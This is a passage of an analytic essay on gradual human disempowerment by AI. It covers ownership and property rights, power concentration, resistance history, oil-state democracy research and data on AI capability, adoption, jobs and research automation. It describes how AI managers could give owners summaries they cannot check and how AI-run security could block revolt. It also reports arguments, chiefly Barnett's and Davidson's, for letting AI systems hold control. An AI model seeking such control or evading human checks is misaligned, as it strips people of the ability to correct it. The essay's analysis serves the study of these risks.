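In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge grants that humanity might live comfortably as a class of investors, and that this may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective, but he does not think ownership will secure it. Kulveit cites the essay on the difficulty of knowing what to own while technology is transforming the economy. A fund that holds a slice of every listed company could miss most of the growth if it happens in unlisted companies. One commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic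 or xAI. Another answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. They are therefore a reason to expect rich investors, rather than AI, to pull ahead of everyone else.

### Who enforces the property rights

Shares have value only while courts and police uphold the owner's claim to them. Kulveit argues that if people lived on capital or on taxes from AI, they would depend more on the state than they do now. Davidson asked why they would, since property already depends completely on the state.

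The reply in the paper's defense was that wages limit the damage. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, made the general point in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If nobody needs the teachers' work, they rely on their pension fund and on whoever enforces its claims.

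Barnett thinks the law could protect people and their property. In an exchange with Turner under Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he points out that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined. Others could kill her and take her property, but she doesn't live in fear, because society maintains laws that protect her. Turner replied by asking whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

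Barnett's comparison leaves out part of why such laws last. Judges and police officers protect a teacher's pension partly because they want the same rules to protect their own. AI systems with property would presumably want property law too, but they might not need it to cover people. Past societies upheld property rights for centuries while denying them to slaves. Turner's comparison also has a weakness, because chimpanzees did not design humans or write the laws that humans grew up under. People would control the legal system at first, but keeping that control would be difficult.

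### Owning without controlling

Income and control can also separate while the law works perfectly. Kulveit cites the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in what those bodies charged and could spend the money. The tax authority still acts in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it does.

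A teacher who owns a small part of a bank through her pension fund already doesn't know how the fund votes, and she couldn't read all the resolutions if she tried. If AI managers cast the votes, she might receive a larger pension and a clear summary of how they had served her interests, but she would be even less able to judge whether the summary was true. The trustees would have much the same problem unless they kept enough expertise to question the managers and enough authority to replace them.

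One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. He argued that this precedent suggests a violent takeover by AI in a few countries and a peaceful surrender in the rest. The criticism is fair, because the example shows that an owner can keep his title after losing control but is poor evidence that people would lose control without a fight.

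Owners may also come to want different things. Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they will decide which books, films and companions to buy. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want to buy. For example, he says that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture.

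The commenter who raised Charles I was more hopeful about culture. He suggested that the French court read Voltaire because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce, so even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, their work might still be as entertaining as everyone else's, and people could choose the side they preferred.

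### Power in the hands of a few

If wages disappear, most income will go to the small fraction of people who own a lot of capital. Davidson therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated. He agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that governments may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need. But he does not see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power too if they had truthful AI to advise them and only a few rivals to bargain with. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

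That figure is one person's guess, but others share the view behind it. A reader commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", and cites comments by the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger that take the same position.

Davidson distinguishes this outcome from a coup, in which a group uses AI to seize power illegally. The slower outcome doesn't require anyone to seek power. Owners and officials let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, and everyone else loses influence.

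This would be little comfort to the teachers, who would have no more say over the bank if five billionaires decided its policy than if AI systems did. The difference still matters for the future, because a human ruler can die, change his mind or lose a power struggle, and some person could still change course. It also matters for prevention, because limits on wealth and checks on leaders would help against a small ruling group but would do less about a government that no person was really directing. Concentrated power could itself be an existential catastrophe if it became permanent.

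Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people control large states and companies. He says the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. He thinks a government's AI systems could serve either the state in general or a particular president. In the first case, people will end up approving whatever the systems propose. In the second, a republic has become a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why AI systems that served the state would not pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people.

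Davidson's argument works best for organisations with one clear master. A founder who owns most of a company can tell its AI what he wants and notice if he doesn't get it. The pension fund has 200,000 owners, trustees who change every few years, and instructions that nobody agreed on in detail. Democratic governments are more like the fund. Spreading power protects people from dictators, but it also lets an institution drift more easily without anyone noticing that they have lost control.

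Rulers might also give power away knowingly. One of the paper's defenders imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting his AI do as it pleases with his domain afterwards. If enough people took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson replied that this scenario still depended on misaligned AI, because an aligned system would keep representing its owner's interests. The defender disagreed, saying that people make short-sighted choices even when nobody has misled them.

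### Whether the people in charge have to be people

A moral disagreement underlies these predictions. Davidson thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a future society might see human decision-making as people now see letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are what they would have wanted. On this view, self-government is valuable only for its results.

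Barnett goes further and questions judging the results only by their effect on people. In his comment on Kulveit and colleagues, he compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. He says most people don't regret that, because aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and everyone else gained. He argues that if AI systems can have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too. He compares AI systems to children, whom parents allow to grow up and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. He considers the line between biological and silicon-based minds arbitrary and would rather draw one between minds that can feel and those that cannot.

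Barnett had also complained that writers on AI use "disempowerment" too loosely. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he said its definition did not separate a world where people receive less than 1% of income but live very well from one where they suffer oppression or extinction. Distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment answers part of this complaint.

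The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker than it looks. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who could clearly suffer and enjoy life. Their children could become lawyers, voters and factory owners in the new order, whereas people could not become AI systems. Some aristocracies also lost power violently, as the Russian nobility did in 1917.

Barnett's argument also depends on AI systems having experiences, or at least interests that deserve weight. If they don't, a civilisation they ran for their own purposes might contain nothing of value to anyone. Davidson describes such a case, in which people tell themselves that fulfilling an AI's wish to make paperclips may be a good use of resources, even though it is worth nothing by their own standards.

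Others care less about who is in charge than about what the successors are like. Another reader commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks human disempowerment is acceptable if "a better and smarter system" replaces people. That leaves open what "better" means and who decides. Intelligence alone would not make a system better, since a very capable system could still care about nothing that people value.

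In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield asks what reasons there are to delay the end of the human species. He argues that the most important ones are partial: they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may exist as well, but he expects them eventually to favour hastening the end. Extinction goes well beyond a loss of control, but the distinction applies to both, and it offers a way to take both sides seriously. People may want their grandchildren to have a say in how they live without believing that human beings matter more than every other possible mind, just as they can put their own families first without thinking them the best in the world.

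Partial reasons like hers are a sound basis for keeping control, but they would not justify cruelty to AI systems that could suffer. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI system has experiences, which favours keeping decisions reversible. If people stay in charge, they can later share power with AI systems that turn out to deserve it, whereas giving up control permanently would leave them unable to correct a mistake.

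## Whether people would resist, and with what leverage

People who want a say in how they live may fight to keep it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that researchers who warn of a gradual loss of control describe a society heading for catastrophe with almost no opposition. He notes that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

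### Feedback that slows the danger

Jedlička finds that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh rely only on positive feedback, which reinforces a change, as when companies that profit from replacing workers lobby for laws that let others do the same. Negative feedback works against a change, as would happen if layoffs drove people to join a union and resist further layoffs.

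He blames this on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A weaker version accepts that society also shapes technology but treats technology as the stronger force. Jedlička grants that this approach is useful, since energy limits, for example, will constrain AI whatever anyone wants. But it leads forecasters to project technical and economic trends while assuming that people's attitudes won't change. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

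Jedlička's criticism applies only partly to Kulveit and colleagues. They describe managers, ministers and customers handing work to AI because they benefit or because their rivals have already done so, so people's incentives drive the change. They also discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts, though mainly to explain why these would become less effective. The criticism is fairer for the years before that happens, which they discuss much less.

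### How opposition could form

Jedlička expects reactions to AI to depend on what people believe is happening, just as a sound bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a company cuts jobs because of its own bad decisions and the public blames AI, the political effect may be much the same as if AI had taken the jobs. Opposition could therefore begin before AI has done much harm. But people could also fail to notice a real loss of influence, or blame foreign competitors for it.

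Beliefs have political consequences once organisations take them up, as socialist parties did with Marx's account of industrial society. Jedlička imagines two opposing camps. "AI-loyalists" would include the owners and employees of AI companies and everyone else who depended on those companies for a living. "Anti-AI radicals" would come from groups that had lost jobs or autonomy. He thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than workers did in the past, because many are highly skilled professionals. He lists three early signs of resistance: hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union bargaining over AI.

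It is hard to predict when discontent will turn into action. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 work on thresholds Jedlička cites, explained why with an example about rioters that applies equally well to bank staff. Suppose 100 loan officers are considering a strike. One will walk out alone, another will join once one colleague is out, a third once two are out, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 end up on strike. But if the second officer waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first walks out and nobody follows. A survey of the staff would hardly distinguish the two groups, even though only the first group's strike would close the bank.

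Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union's social security and worker protections may help it absorb job losses. The Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people say about it, while the United States relies more on voluntary measures. He thinks the uniform outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a "global and permanent" loss of influence, is unlikely. Early political decisions can also have lasting effects. Britain settled a long dispute over railway track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others.

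These differences would help if some countries kept people in charge and could withstand competition from those that did not. Even one such country would show others an alternative. The railway example is less encouraging, because changing the gauge was very expensive once a country had laid its tracks. An early decision to rely on AI could be just as hard to reverse.

Jedlička's last mechanism is psychological. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value will try to get it back. A woman whose AI assistant constantly tells her what to eat, buy and say may rebel against it. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow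 up with AI companions may defend AI as fiercely as others oppose it, so psychology gives more reason to expect people to divide over AI than to resist it.

### Upheaval before the technology arrives

Many forecasts include a "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI's capabilities grow explosively and transform society. They usually expect social upheaval to accompany or follow the technology, but Jedlička argues that it could come first. If enough people believe that such AI is near, they may respond with protests, laws, investment or violence that change what AI becomes. He calls this a "social singularity". The term applies only when these reactions are powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a backlash alone does not qualify.

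A prediction of runaway AI could prove false because it provokes people to prevent it. But governments and companies might ignore the warnings, or governments might suppress any unrest and end up stronger than before. Jedlička allows for all these outcomes, which makes his theory difficult to test. He accepts that it is not a complete predictive model and that his historical comparisons are only illustrations.

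His argument shows that we should not assume the public would stay passive, but he does not claim that people would win. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolution came "out of the blue". By then, people might have much less power to make it succeed.

### What resistance has won

English textile workers known as Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. They objected to falling pay and to employers who used machines to make cheaper goods with less skilled labour. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised pay. The government sent thousands of troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The pay rises did not last, and the machines spread.

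Farm labourers did better in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work, and demanded higher wages. Many farmers raised pay, and some put their machines away. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Most of the wage gains faded, and in 1834 a new Poor Law made life harsher for people without work. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their former scale. Farmers still needed the labourers at harvest, and they knew that barns were easy to burn. Fear of further disorder also strengthened the case for the 1832 reform of Parliament, although most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

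In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Studios could not make new series without writers, so the union was able to win limits on the use of AI. Under the new contract, studios could not require writers to use AI or treat text written by AI as a writer's source material, which could have reduced the writer's pay and credit. Studios also had to tell writers if material they gave them came from AI. The union did not win a ban on using scripts to train AI, and only reserved the right to challenge such use. The contract was due to expire in May 2026, so writers could keep these protections only by bargaining for them again.

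In 2026, AI employees wrote a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Texas paused approvals of data centres. A letter cannot force a company to act, but its signatories can resign, which matters as long as the company would struggle to replace them. Texas's leverage comes from data centres' need for land, electricity and permission to operate. It does not depend on anyone's labour, so it could last longer than the employees' leverage, provided officials are willing to use it. Both actions are too recent to show a lasting gain, and a developer that cannot build in one state can look for a site in another.

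The Swing rioters and the writers gained most from employers who still needed them. The Luddites had less leverage, because employers could find other workers to run the machines and the state could send soldiers to guard them.

### When nobody needs the strikers

People can lose their leverage even if they remain willing to resist. Suppose a bank needs at least 40 of its 100 loan officers at work to keep lending, so a strike by 61 will stop it. If AI takes over most of the work and the bank needs only two officers, 99 have to strike to stop lending. If it needs none, even a strike by all 100 won't stop it.

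Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear the same for governments, which have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, Kulveit compares countries run mostly by AI to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes.

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to stop any revolution, and he criticizes them for barely exploring open conflict. But if they are right about the security forces, more anger would not help resisters much. Jedlička gives reasons to expect anger but says little about how people could overcome forces that did not depend on human soldiers.

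People can still vote when no one needs their work. Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of how much political influence people keep when their government can fund itself without them.

### What oil did to democracy

One of the best-known studies of this question is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) by the political scientist Michael Ross, which used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross measured each country's exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of its economy, and its level of democracy five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's earlier level of democracy.

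A rise of one standard deviation in oil dependence was associated with a fall of 0.49 points in a country's democracy score over five years. For a country that relied on oil exports as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. Ross points out that farming brings less export income to the state and employs a larger share of workers. This fits the idea that governments listen more to people they need, though his figures cannot separate the effect of employment from that of export income.

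The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross estimated that a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, having exported none before, would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He saw no harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

These comparisons could mislead because oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that also affect democracy, such as their colonial history. To account for such differences, Ross also compared each country only with itself over time. He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was then no longer statistically significant.

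In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies covered too few years and confused the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They assembled data going back to 1800, mostly compared countries with their own past, and found no evidence that resources held back democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, and found that resource wealth seemed to harm democracy in eight, help it in 19 and have no clear effect in 26. Andersen and Ross replied that this was like testing a drug without a control group. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but states without oil had democratised further and faster.

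Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, authoritarian states became democratic at almost the same rate whether or not they produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year. After 1980, states below that level became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a threshold of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. Andersen and Ross think this is because governments took control of oil income from foreign companies in the 1970s, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. According to one study they cite, the government share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

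The estimated effect was real but modest. If the turning point is set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it is set at 1984, the score fell by 4.7 points. Oil explained about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross believe these figures are too low because they combine democracies with authoritarian states, and other studies find a stronger effect in authoritarian states alone, but oil was still clearly one influence among many.

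Later research has mostly supported the link. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. He adds that no authoritarian country with high oil and gas income had become a democracy since 1960. Studies agree much less about countries that were already democratic. Some find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find harm in poorer countries. In Latin America, however, dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on work by Thad Dunning.

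The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kulveit's. Money that does not depend on citizens seems to help authoritarian rulers stay in power, but it has not reliably turned democracies into dictatorships. Who receives the money also matters, since oil held back democracy only after governments took most of the profits. AI profits go first to companies, but a government that taxed them heavily would be closer to an oil state's position.

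### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the oil comparison to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that states and companies invest in people largely because people bring them money or can threaten their power. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but a state that gained nothing economically from schools would have less reason to pay for them.

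Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one associated with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and armed forces, and its oil will eventually run out, so it has some reason to develop other industries. AI could run these too, and it would keep improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries began to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, that would be a warning sign.

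They present this as the likely outcome if nobody intervenes. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar danger more cautiously. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he says AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but he calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

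Norway is the obvious counterexample. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway had before the oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country was already a stable democracy with little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

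Norway shows that a democracy can share enormous oil and gas wealth with its citizens. But Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and run the state, so their example can't tell us what happens when citizens' work is no longer needed. The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens receive generous public benefits but cannot vote their rulers out of office. Dependence on the state has brought these citizens comfort but little political influence, which is close to relative disempowerment.

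Oil wealth can also leave people in misery. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

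Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on public welfare when they fear a revolt. If so, Omanis had leverage even though the state did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from an AI-powered state. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat passes, and AI surveillance and drones could prevent a credible threat from forming. They conclude that an authoritarian state with such AI would probably neglect its people, and that democracy is likely to be necessary to avoid this.

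### Pensioners and their votes

Pensioners in democracies can have a lot of influence without working. In 2024 the British government withdrew winter fuel payments from about ten million pensioners, keeping them only for the poorest. After a public outcry and heavy losses in local elections, it restored the payments the following year to everyone over pension age with an income of up to £35,000, about nine million people. The pensioners won because they vote in large numbers and because many younger people thought the cut was unfair, not because employers or the army needed them.

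Votes have not always protected pensioners. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, under agreements with the international lenders that were keeping the state solvent. Pensioners protested and voted, but the government needed the lenders' money more urgently than the pensioners' approval. A government that depended on a few AI companies for most of its revenue could face a similar choice between those companies and its voters.

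If AI did nearly all the work, most adults would be in the position of pensioners, but unlike today's pensioners, they would be an overwhelming majority of voters. However, much of the support for pensions comes from a sense that retired people have earned them, and people who had never worked could not make that argument. Societies do support children and severely disabled people who may never have a job, so a sense of obligation need not depend on past work, though it might not extend to almost everyone.

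Drago and Laine count votes among the reasons powerful institutions care about people, and the record of oil-rich democracies suggests they are right. People who don't work, such as pensioners, can have influence where elections already decide who governs and citizens can still punish a government that ignores them. They have much less influence in authoritarian states, where people have to threaten disorder to be heard. Even in a democracy, if a defeated government refused to leave, they would need civil servants, police officers and soldiers to stop obeying it, but AI might be doing those jobs instead.

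## How fast work and decisions are passing to AI

Oil states can fund themselves without most of their citizens' work. Whether AI will soon let other governments do the same depends on how fast it spreads, and "spread" can mean four things. For a bank that lends to small businesses, capability is how well an AI system could judge a loan application. Adoption is the bank's decision to use the system. Replacement happens if the bank then employs fewer loan officers, and authority passes to the system if nobody checks its answer before the money goes out.

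Only AI capability has a long record of exponential growth, and whether its growth looks exponential depends on the unit of measurement. The share of US firms using AI is rising by a few percentage points a year. The clearest signs of lost jobs are among young workers in certain occupations. The AI company Anthropic reports that its models have quickly come to lead much of its research, but few other organisations publish anything comparable.

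### Capability

The best-known measure of AI capability is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled professional takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

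The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

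In January METR (2026) published estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. They depend heavily on the starting date.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the last row probably overstates the speed a little. People now usually quote a doubling time of four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

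The trend held up in one detailed check. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it sometimes rests on a few attempts or on a guess. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

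METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Since May it has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the best models now fail so few of its tasks. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

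### Exponential in what unit?

Whether AI capability grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. We could call one model twice as big an advance as another only if every step on the scale meant the same amount of improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

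Another popular measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen linearly since late 2024, by about 14 points a year. The writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, linear growth of 14 points a year on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which doubles about every four months.

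The progress is still real, since models can clearly do longer tasks than they could a year ago. But nobody can tell from either chart when a system will be able to run a bank's lending.

### From test tasks to real work

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its testers approach each task like new employees, without the background that makes experienced colleagues faster. Its tasks come from a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score.

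Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both rates rose quickly, but METR had already estimated in the spring that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more.

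In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. The companies' staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

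In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

AI can still make people much faster without replacing them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A bank could use a similar gain to halve its staff or double its lending, and the pilot does not show which it would choose.

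### Adoption

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double, a period in which METR's horizon would double about seven times.

Firms' plans suggest no sudden jump in AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and early May, 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to within six months. Such expectations have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI by the middle of that year, and about as many were, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

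Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Growth since then has been slower, but answers to the two questions may not be comparable.

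The figure also counts every firm equally, whether it is a bakery or a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the share rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The share is higher still among individuals. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

The share of firms using AI can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The amount of work each firm gives to AI has no such limit, and at the most advanced companies it is growing extremely fast. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report on OpenAI's figures, says that agents' daily work per researcher rose from the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. By mid-October, more than two thirds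 of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The Census question can't detect this increase, because it would count OpenAI as a firm that uses AI both before and after. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore compatible with a very fast handover of work inside some firms.

### Jobs and wages

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the labour share should fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This figure excludes government, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% that Jan Kulveit and colleagues cite for the whole economy.

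The low figure for workers' share of income is weak evidence of AI's effect. Most of the long decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before firms could buy anything like today's systems. The share can also fall without anyone losing a job if profits grow faster than pay, as they have at companies that sell chips for AI. The cause may not matter much to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since workers' share of spending power shrinks either way. But firms still need their staff if the fall comes from high profits.

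In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of US payroll data. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version a year earlier. The first version also found that older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

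Wu's September 2026 findings on graduates suggest the opposite. Both results could be right, because a graduate who cannot get a job as a programmer may find one in sales. She would then be missing from the figures for programmers but still counted in those for graduates as a whole.

Economists also disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed occupations include a lot of software work, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a firm in trouble would not distort the result. This method accounts for a firm that cuts jobs of all kinds, but it works less well for one that responds to high interest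 rates by hiring no trainee programmers, because trainees take years to pay off.

The pattern fits what one would expect AI to do first. Junior staff tend to get well-defined tasks like METR's, and a bank can more easily leave a departing trainee's job unfilled than dismiss an experienced officer. The gap widened from 13% to 19% in a year, which deserves attention, but a society in which employers no longer need people would be a far larger change.

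### Who makes the decisions

The fastest reported change is at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts if it reaches the fourth level of Anthropic's automation scale, where Claude takes the lead and people supervise.

That is at least a 26-fold increase in six months, but two observations can't establish an exponential trend, and the share would reach 100% before it quadrupled. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The result would be inflated if the models underrated human contributions, or if staff began recording less of their part. Leading a project under supervision is also a limited kind of authority, because someone at Anthropic still decides which projects to start, what counts as success and whether to release the result.

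METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not yet through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. This is hard to reconcile with Claude leading a quarter of the work, unless "leads" includes many cases in which a person stays closely involved.

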